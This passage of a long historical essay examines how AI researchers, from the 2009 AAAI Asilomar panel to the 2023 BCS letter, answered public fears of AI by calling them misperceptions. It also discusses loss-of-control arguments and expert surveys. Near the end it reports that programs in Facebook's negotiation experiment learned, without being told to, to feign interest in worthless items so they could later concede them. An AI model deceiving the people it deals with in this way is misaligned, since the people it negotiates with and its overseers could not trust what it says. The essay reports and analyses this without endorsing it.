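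The subgroup on shorter-term problems was more worried about criminals. It described malicious software that could study a person for a long time and then secretly do the victim serious harm. Campbell, reporting on the panel's first public briefing, described a smartphone virus that would monitor the owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details and then impersonate the owner with little help from the thieves. Most of the researchers thought they could write such a virus. "If we could do it, they could," said Mitchell, meaning organised criminals. The chairs wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet done it, but they wanted defensive research to begin "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Other recommendations covered privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, legal liability, and the ethics of machines that seem to care about people.

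The panel believed that the public was wrong about later AI and that the hazard was small, but it did not think communication could replace research. It recommended both, so quoting only the "overall comfort" leaves out half of its advice.

The two halves don't fit together very well, however. Some members wanted more work to define an intelligence explosion and separate its possible forms, and the report said this would probably improve understanding of how likely one was. If researchers had not yet defined the event, it was early to tell the public that it was unlikely. The panel was also more willing to act without evidence on crime than on loss of control. Its members could imagine the virus in detail but not a machine that redesigned itself, which was a good reason to work on the virus first but did not make loss of control unlikely.

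"Low likelihood" also came without a number or a date. According to Campbell, the members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, which is a narrower claim than that it is unlikely ever to happen. If a member had put the chance of one within 50 years at 2%, and the chance that it would end in disaster at 25% (both figures are invented), the risk of disaster would be 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or one in 200. That risk is low, but few people would feel comfortable flying with an airline that lost one flight in 200.

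### The comparison with recombinant DNA

The panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had picked the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place" for reflection, and also because the earlier meeting stood for social responsibility among scientists. But they noted that the biologists had faced a more urgent situation, with a fast-moving technique and a recent pause in some of their own experiments. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which AI researchers themselves found rather disappointing.

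The panel was right that AI was less urgent than recombinant DNA had been. A biologist in 1975 could have carried out a risky experiment within weeks, while nobody in 2009 had a machine that could redesign itself. But the biologists also treated their own ignorance differently. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that the dangers were extremely difficult to evaluate, and gave this as their reason for considerable caution.

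The biologists allowed most of the work to go ahead, with precautions that rose with the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to wear lab coats and not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. The most dangerous ones required air locks, a shower on the way out, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air. The biologists also planned to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. They postponed a few experiments, such as those with DNA containing toxin genes. They expected to revise all of this as they learned more, and said that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected.

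The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which summarises an investigation Katja Grace did for the AI safety group, concludes that the specific dangers "turned out to be effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known this at the time. The meeting seems to have improved general laboratory safety, and it plausibly averted regulation. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* recounts that one of the biologists warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. Participants were better at seeing the risks of other people's experiments than of their own.

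A sceptic on the AAAI panel could reasonably have cited 1975 as a case of scientists raising a mistaken alarm. But the biologists' method didn't depend on the alarm being right, because they based each precaution on what they believed at the time and left room to change it. Although the AAAI panel had no physical hazard to contain, it could have named the developments that would have worried it more, such as a program that improved its own methods of learning without human help, and said what researchers should do if one appeared. Horvitz told The New York Times that some research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory, but the interim report doesn't mention the idea.

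### The briefing and the headlines

The panel first presented its findings on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena, about a month before the written report. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists an hour-long session moderated by Horvitz and Selman, with six other speakers. The six included the chairs of the subgroups on nearer-term and legal questions, but not McAllester, whose group had drafted the advice on reassurance.

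Ten days later, a *New York Times* headline said scientists were worried that machines might outsmart man, which would have given anyone who read no further the reverse of the panel's message. A caption under a photograph of a robot that could plug itself in read "Servant now, master later?" Further down, the article reported that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and thought Hal, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off.

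AI researchers had some cause to complain about the press here. But the researchers themselves raised the other worries in the article, about robots that kill without human orders, criminals with speech synthesisers, and people losing their jobs. The chairs' report of the following month does not discuss job losses.

Mitchell, a member of the panel, told the newspaper that he had arrived at the meeting very optimistic and left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to talk to the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

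### The missing rationale

The panel had advised scientists to share the rationale for their comfort, but its interim report hardly gave one. *The New York Times* had said a full report was due by the end of the year. When a book on the singularity reprinted Horvitz and Selman in 2012, the text still said that the final report had not been issued. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel offered the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, but nothing later. The panel seems never to have finished the full report. A later AAAI presidential panel did produce one, which AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes.

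Campbell's account suggests some of the missing reasons. He wrote that most members were sceptical because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Thomas Dietterich, a member from Oregon State University, told him that much AI research aimed at systems that were good at one narrow task. Both points were true in 2009, but they describe what researchers were working on then, which could change.

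Dietterich and Horvitz later made the more technical argument that an intelligence explosion runs counter to the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They didn't spell it out, but the usual version starts from the fact that in some planning problems, each additional item doubles the number of plans to compare. If a machine can just manage 50 items, one that is 1,000 times faster can manage only about 60, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. A machine that made itself much faster might therefore get only slightly better at such problems.

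This is a serious argument, but it applies to finding perfect solutions to the hardest cases. Samuel's checkers program could not examine every choice, and it still beat him. To be dangerous, a machine would have to outdo people, who face the same limits. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility deeply. They thought self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability, and that even a fairly unintelligent system could be dangerous if people gave it control of weapons or financial markets.

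McAllester was not reassured. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked to him that July and described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought computers could surpass people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became actually helpful. An "AI chain reaction", his term for an intelligence explosion, would follow. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning were beyond any machine.

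Someone later emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale. In a reply he let the correspondent publish, McAllester said that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he personally thought a chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." The report's phrase "overall comfort" allowed for a dissenting minority, but readers could not have known that it included the chair of the group that gave the advice.

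Critics soon objected to the advice. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, agreed that the films were unrealistic and even that people might not lose control of their machines. He feared what the people in control would do, for example with robot armies that could keep a dictator in power. In a response printed with the 2012 version of the report, Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, attributed the panel's outlook to disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He named deep learning, which uses many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain, as a promising area, and warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios could be a historic mistake. In a second response, Vinge was more relaxed. He liked the panel's emphasis on collaboration between people and machines, and expected more and more people to get involved, "mostly for happy reasons".

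### The One Hundred Year Study

The panel's most lasting result was a Stanford University programme to assess AI and its effects every five years for a century. Horvitz proposed it to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted in June. Grosz and Stone (2018), who had both been on the AAAI panel and later led the new project, date its launch to that December. The programme's first report followed in 2016.

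In his founding memo, Horvitz proposed 18 topics, including loss of control, which he discussed more openly than the 2009 report had. He noted that scientists as well as novelists had raised the possibility, and asked whether it could happen, how, and what research would make it less likely. He thought progress on verifying safe behaviour would help.

In the memo, Horvitz still treated public anxiety as a problem in its own right. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and he wondered whether fear of losing control might slow or shut down important research. His concern extended beyond his profession, since he believed that hospitals' slowness to adopt existing AI methods was causing unnecessary deaths. He thought the harm from such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns people had voiced about AI.

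He suggested that studies could reduce anxiety either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. The memo doesn't discuss the possibility that a study could find a real danger that nobody yet knew how to reduce, in which case anxiety ought to rise. Horvitz was willing to look at bad outcomes in detail. TechCentral's *Scientists gather to plot AI doomsday scenarios* (2017) reports that he and the physicist Lawrence Krauss brought experts together in Arizona to discuss the worst that could happen and how to stop it.

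### What the panel could have known in 2009

Bart Selman, the other chair, later explained the panel's mood in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that members saw a need for careful study but no great urgency, because the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Selman described Thrun's self-driving car of 2005 as effectively blind. The breakthrough came from deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed far more data and computing power. Selman wrote that nobody had predicted it and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks.

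Later accounts by other members give the panel more credit. Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list the possibility of technical surprises among the panel's findings, with deep learning as an example. Horvitz (2016), in a work of the same title, says the panel advised readiness for a jump in machine learning. He also summarises its view of superintelligence as "differences on concerns", whereas the 2009 report described overall scepticism. McAllester's remarks from July 2009 confirm that members disagreed. But the published report has no warning of a jump in machine learning, and Selman's recollection suggests the opposite. Grosz may have added the example of deep learning with hindsight.

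The panel missed a breakthrough that most of the field also missed, so it would be unfair to blame the panel for that. Its doubts about an early intelligence explosion were reasonable, given how little AI could do in 2009 and how often the field had disappointed people. It was also right to ask for research on verification and criminal misuse before either became urgent.

The panel's members had less excuse for discounting the warnings on the grounds that they came from outsiders. Wiener's argument about badly stated purposes had been in print for 49 years, and the panel's own terms of reference cited Good. Some people inside AI were also discussing the subject. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule*, from a 2009 meeting of researchers who wanted to build general AI, lists a workshop with a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and a panel on whether machine intelligence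 might advance suddenly. Those researchers were on the margins of the field, and some of their ideas were wild, but the AAAI panel could have answered their arguments in writing.

The advice to reassure the public is harder to defend than the scepticism behind it. With what it knew by August 2009, the panel could have told the public that most members did not expect an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future, that the chair of the relevant subgroup thought one was possible within decades, and that nobody had studied the question closely.

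## The appeal to expert agreement after the warnings of 2014

In 2014, warnings about AI began to come from people far more famous than anyone on the AAAI panel. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, arguing that a machine much more intelligent than its makers could do catastrophic damage while pursuing whatever goal they gave it. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

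Many AI researchers answered that these men did not work in AI, that the people who did were not worried, and that human-level AI was a long way off. The evidence for these claims was uneven, and even if all of them had been true, they would not have shown that the field had a communication problem, as they seemed to.

### The *Popular Science* article

Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from the March 2015 issue, makes the whole argument in a few hundred words. The writer granted that the industry would need standards, for example on the ethics of self-driving cars. But he or she argued that AI was so complex that even Musk and Hawking did not necessarily understand it, and that they had drawn their assumptions "more from science fiction than the real world". According to the article, few people who worked in AI were particularly worried about runaway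 superintelligence.

Three researchers backed this up. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said the field was far from building anything the public should worry about. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, thought that human-level AI was a difficult goal, "if not hopeless" in the magazine's paraphrase, and that superintelligence was therefore not worth discussing for the foreseeable future. Yoshua Bengio, who headed a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, said people in his field worried instead about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it confused the public and might turn away investors and students. He also feared that someone who believed the claims of extreme danger "might take people like us as targets".

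The writer concluded that the AI community's most urgent task was "the branding challenge, not the technological one". George added that researchers had an obligation to educate the public about "the difference between Hollywood and reality".

The magazine wrote the sentence about branding, and it quotes none of the three researchers as saying that AI posed no technical problem. Bengio was talking about the effects of fear, which would be much the same whether or not the fear was justified. His concern for his colleagues' safety was reasonable either way. His concern about investors is harder to reconcile with the rest of the article, which reports that as many as 170 startups were pursuing AI and that Google had just paid $400 million for DeepMind, an AI company. The magazine's evidence that few insiders were worried consisted of three interviews, two of them with people whose employers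 were building AI.

Futurism reported that Bengio was still objecting to the *Terminator* films in 2019. But Asterisk's *Why Worry?* noted that by 2023 he had publicly stated his own concern about AI.

*Fortune* ran a similar piece the same month, Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015), which quoted five people who thought the worries overblown. Two of them, an economist discussing jobs and an ethicist discussing responsibility for drone strikes, did not mention superintelligence. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of a machine intelligence company, did deny the danger, at least for the coming decades, and said that people could easily change direction if a new threat appeared. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, said he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI, partly because "we will be very proactive" in how they used it. Since his forecast partly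 assumed that people would take precautions, it is hardly a reason not to take them.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, a former member of the AAAI panel who was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and pollution there might kill many of them, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

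The interviewer asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said that translation software like Baidu's had "read" more matching English and Chinese text than a person could in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. This was a good observation about 2015 from someone who had built such systems, but as the interviewer pointed out, it did not answer the question about 40 years. Ng said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and added, "I don't know".

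Ng gave more detail in a Quora answer, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*. He wrote that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. The supply of labelled examples limited its progress. Researchers hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, which is far more plentiful, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". If so, nobody could be confident that its consequences were centuries away. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, later got most of their ability from unlabelled text.

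The comparison with Mars has other problems. Settlers would see overcrowding develop over decades and could respond. In 2015, several companies, including Baidu, were spending heavily to make AI more capable, but none was spending billions to overcrowd Mars. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

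Ng's narrower point, that he could not see how to work on the problem productively, deserves more respect, because research on a machine nobody can describe may well be wasted. But researchers can find out whether useful work exists by looking for it. In June 2016 six researchers, three of them at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of problems that people could study on existing kinds of system. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it that vases matter.

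Ng also wrote that worries about killer AI were already causing policy makers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he named no policy maker and no sum of money. He wanted them to address job losses instead, a problem he raised in both the interview and the Quora answer. He later told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was hiding that problem.

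### Outsiders, insiders and distant dates

Hawking, Musk and Bostrom were outsiders, but Russell co-wrote the field's leading textbook and shared Bostrom's concern. Splinter's own article mentions that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google. He thought AI could be used for good or bad, a milder view than Musk's, but he wanted precautions. A physicist's ignorance of machine learning was a good reason to check what he said about it, but the argument still deserved consideration when a machine learning researcher made it too.

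The claim that insiders were not worried could be checked against a survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked the most-cited AI scientists how human-level AI would turn out for humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the answers in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. On average, the scientists gave a 40% probability to an outcome that was "on balance good", the highest for any category, and 8% to an existential catastrophe. They were mostly hopeful, but few people would call 8% negligible. There may also have been a few very worried respondents behind that average, among many who weren't worried at all. Muehlhauser advised against relying too heavily on such surveys, because AI scientists are experts at building systems but have a mixed record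 at forecasting.

The two sides agreed more about when human-level AI would arrive than the headlines suggested. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected it later than AI scientists tended to. Anyone who replied that superintelligence was far off was telling them something they already believed. The two men wanted research to start early because they thought it would take several decades to make human-level AI safe.

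Many researchers were also refuting a claim that Muehlhauser had not made. He worried that a machine would pursue its goal with every resource it could get, and harm people as a side effect. Ng talked instead about software turning evil, and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told *Fortune* that it was unrealistic to expect computers to start "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Muehlhauser had already explained that he expected neither. The public had some reason to miss this distinction, since Musk had compared AI research to "summoning the demon" and journalists often illustrated the subject with killer robots.

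The confusion continued in Salon's *Who's afraid of the A.I. wolf?* (2017), where the investor and AI researcher Adam Coates blamed fears of Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, on "too many sci-fi films and charlatan attention-grabbing". The software developer Ben Brown, also quoted there, said that contemporary AI "only does what we tell it to do", which was almost word for word IBM's slogan of the 1950s. But Brown also said he was really scared by the scale at which companies now used algorithms such as Facebook's news feed. He thought nobody fully understood or controlled these algorithms, which would mean that doing what we tell them to do is not much of a safeguard.

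Even if every worried person had been an outsider and the danger had been far off, researchers would still have had to decide whether to work on it. ITIF (2015), a technology think tank in Washington, reported on a panel discussion in which Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University argued that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. She was not alarmed, but she did not conclude that the field only needed better publicity. She called for more research funding to build protections into future systems.

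Some people who were worried about AI risk also adopted a version of the deficit model. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, analysed their root causes, and suggested interventions that might reduce them among AI researchers, though a researcher with a good objection to Bostrom would presumably have preferred an answer.

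### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data in an *MIT Technology Review* article headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, "the people who should really know" mostly didn't believe in such a threat.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows. The fellowship honours people who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

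| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported that 92.5% of the experts placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The poll was good evidence that senior AI researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, which was useful to anyone who had read in a newspaper that it was about to arrive.

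Etzioni had not asked about a threat, although the headline was about one. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed this out in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They also revealed that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Etzioni's reasoning would thus classify Russell, one of the most prominent critics of the field's complacency, as unworried. It would also classify Bostrom that way, because he had written that he thought the experts he surveyed should have put more weight on later dates.

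An invented example shows why a question about dates can't measure concern. Anne and Ben are both Fellows. Anne is certain that superintelligence won't arrive in the next 25 years. She gives it a 60% chance of arriving in the 25 years after that, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the risk over 50 years is

0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3%.

Ben is sure superintelligence will arrive in 20 years, but puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. In the poll, Anne counts as one of the reassuring majority and Ben as one of the six who expected superintelligence soonest, yet Anne thinks the risk is 30 times as high as Ben does. If she also believes making superintelligence safe will take 30 years of research and that it could arrive in 26 years, she should conclude that the research needed to start four years ago.

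Dafoe and Russell noted that Bostrom had asked his experts about harm. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure is more relevant than any of Etzioni's, but it is not very solid, because only 29 of the 100 researchers replied and "on balance bad" covers many outcomes short of extinction. Dafoe and Russell also joked that Etzioni could have run the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". This would have been misleading too, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

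Their own example of expert confidence was Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People remember Rutherford because he was so badly wrong, and Herbert Simon's forecast about computer chess was wrong in the other direction, so we can't judge from either case how much to trust the Fellows. But Rutherford's mistake does show that an expert can know a technology's present limits better than anyone and still fail to foresee the next idea.

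Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his poll as unique data, but his short reply did not address the objection that he had used answers about dates to report on threats.

Etzioni had already conceded much of the point in an interview in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016). He said that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, and that his complaint was about urgency. His best evidence came from a contest rather than the poll. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and no entry scored above 60%, even though the organisers used only the multiple-choice questions. That was a fair measure of how far AI had to go in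 2016, but three years later a program from his own institute scored more than 90% on the same kind of test.

### The wording of the official reports

Etzioni also sat on the 17-member panel that wrote the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, published the same month as his article. The panel wrote that "contrary to the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press, it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Horvitz later put that sentence on a slide. Nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to do so in the near future.

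The word "imminent" limited the claim to timing. Russell told a reporter, in an article that gotcha! reposted, that he agreed with that sentence but questioned whether the report was too rosy. The physicist Max Tegmark thought the panel had been too hasty in dismissing the risk of unforeseen advances. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* simplified the cautious statement about timing into a promise about robots' motives.

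The panel's task was to describe life in a North American city up to 2030, and it had not investigated whether superintelligence was dangerous. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. The panel hoped to replace ideas "rooted in science fiction books and movies" with a realistic picture, and the 2018 paper still described general-purpose AI as science fiction. Because the panel set aside the extreme positions at the start, it can't offer its calm conclusion as evidence against them.

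The report also stated the misperception claim clearly, warning that "misunderstandings about what AI is and is not" could fuel opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone, and that badly informed regulation would be a tragic mistake. According to GeekWire, it also warned that fear and suspicion would impede work on making AI safe and reliable. That could happen if frightened politicians banned the research, but fear can also support such work, as it had just led Musk to give $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. Besides asking for publicity, the panel said that society was spending too little on research into AI's effects and should spend more.

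A month later, in October 2016, the US government's National Science and Technology Council published its own assessment, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which is more careful than its reassuring passages suggest. The council described the scenario in which machines escape human control, and said that it had "long been the subject of science fiction stories" and that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It then contrasted this scenario with "a more positive view" that it attributed to many researchers. The passage gave no sign that any researcher held the darker view.

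The council concluded that concern about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It relied on what it called a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. A footnote to that sentence says that expert opinion ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future. Elsewhere, the document cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. It also cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. The council honestly reported good reasons to be uncertain about the date, but those reasons don't show that experts agreed.

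It also argued, without relying on dates, that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified, because the best preparation for later risks was to work on present ones in security, privacy and safety while funding some longer-term research. This is sensible advice about what kind of research to fund, but it is less helpful about how much, since a government that took the fears seriously would presumably spend more.

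The council went further than the AAAI panel by asking researchers which developments would suggest that general AI was approaching. They mentioned programs that could handle broader, less structured tasks, and a single method that could replace several separate ones. They most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned in one task to another. The council's example was a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. It recommended that a government committee watch for such milestones and report on them to senior officials. By 2023 a single chatbot could do all of those language tasks. This was the sort of sign the council had recommended watching for, though it didn't make the chatbot a general intelligence.

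President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes him as saying that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", but that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it coming. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He suspected that its authors knew this was an understatement and used it to avoid alarming the public. He was guessing at their motives, and the report's discussion of human extinction on page 8 makes his guess less plausible.

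Many AI researchers told a British House of Lords committee, for its April 2018 report *AI in the UK*, that the public had an unduly negative view of AI, mainly because of Hollywood and inaccurate reporting. They said this drew attention away from more immediate threats and toward remote ones such as superintelligence. Some feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and wanted to prevent it by engaging the public and building trust in AI.

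The committee accepted part of this. It called AI in popular culture "light-years away" from the more mundane reality. In its summary, which The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quotes and criticises, it wrote that many of the hopes as well as the fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". But two witnesses told the committee that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win research grants. David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought AI researchers were ultimately responsible for making things clear. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* admitted that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks.

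Other witnesses objected to the aim of building trust, because some uses of AI would not deserve it. The historian David Edgerton said that politicians should give people choices and not try to make them embrace changes "dictated from above". The committee agreed more with Edgerton than with the researchers, concluding that the government should not promote "an entirely positive view" of AI and should explain the risks as well as build confidence. Another Lords committee had rejected the deficit model eighteen years earlier, and this one, after hearing it again from AI researchers, mostly declined to adopt their remedy.

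### When the researchers were right to complain

In the same month, April 2018, AI researchers had a much better case against the European Parliament. In February 2017 the Parliament had passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider a new legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Its opening lines mentioned Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and the myth of Pygmalion. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They wrote that it overvalued the abilities of even the most advanced robots and rested on a view of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational press announcements.

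The signatories had good reason to say so. No robot in 2018 had assets to pay damages or could be deterred by a fine, and a manufacturer might have used the robot's legal status to escape paying for its own mistakes. The members of the Parliament were concerned with a real problem, how to assign blame when a machine that learns does something its makers did not foresee. The signatories thought ordinary law could deal with that by holding people and companies, including manufacturers, responsible. Like *Popular Science*, they blamed science fiction, but their complaint was that it made people too impressed by robots.

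The press gave researchers an even better reason to complain in the summer of 2017, when newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system after it invented its own language. Some implied that engineers had done so in a panic.

The actual experiment was less dramatic than the coverage suggested. In June Mike Lewis and his colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech had published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on teaching programs to negotiate. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each program. They first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised to get more points. When the researchers let both programs keep learning from each other, their English broke down into phrases like "balls have zero to me to me to me". The training rewarded good deals but not grammar, so nothing kept the sentences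 readable. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they kept one program fixed while the other practised. Dhruv Batra, one of the authors, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

Batra was right, and so was anyone who used the episode to show how badly newspapers could cover AI. But the paper also contained a result that deserved more attention than the gibberish. Some of the programs learned to pretend to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as an apparent concession. The researchers had only rewarded the programs for getting a good deal and had not programmed them to deceive.

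## Blame shifts from films to hype and AI companies, 2023 to 2026

By the summer of 2023, prominent AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies had publicly expressed concern about the technology's risks. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed that too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

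This was awkward for anyone who had been telling the public that the experts weren't worried, and *The Terminator* was an unlikely explanation for Hinton's concern. New explanations appeared: AI companies were exaggerating what their products could do, a vocal minority of researchers was drowning out the rest, or talk of extinction was hiding the harm that AI was already doing. The people who offered these explanations disagreed about much else, including whether AI was dangerous.

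### The BCS letter

The most traditional reply came from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, it began collecting signatures for an open letter to counter "AI doom". More than 1,370 people had signed by the time BCS published it in July. They included business founders, chief executives and academics, according to Fortune (2023). The academics included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Austin Tate, an emeritus professor at Edinburgh who had spent his career in AI.

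The signatories declared that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would do good as long as people made the right "critical decisions" about how to develop and use it. But if a good outcome depends on those decisions, bad decisions could lead to a bad outcome, and the signatories gave no reason why that outcome couldn't be existential. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, added that AI "won't grow up like The Terminator" and that the technology community did not expect "evil robot overlords". Hinton and Bengio, who didn't expect them either, were worried about capable systems pursuing goals that nobody had meant to give them.

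BCS had a better argument about policy. It thought a pause was unrealistic because some countries and organisations would ignore it and gain an advantage. It preferred to have licensed professionals build AI to technical and ethical standards that other countries would recognise, backed by properly funded regulation. Someone who took the risk of extinction seriously could agree with all of this, since a licensed engineer is presumably less likely to lose control of a system than an unlicensed one. But the objection to a pause also applies to international standards, since some countries and organisations would ignore them and save money by doing so.

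BCS also awards professional qualifications in computing, so it stood to gain from compulsory licences. Critics of the extinction statement often pointed out that its signatories had interests, and the same test should apply to BCS, though its interest is no reason to reject licensing.

The BCS letter is the clearest case of the misperception claim among the replies in this period. It flatly denied the hazard, its chief promoter blamed a film, and it was meant to change the public mood before the British government's AI safety summit that autumn. But BCS also asked for regulation, so it did not think better communication would be enough.

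### The critics of hype

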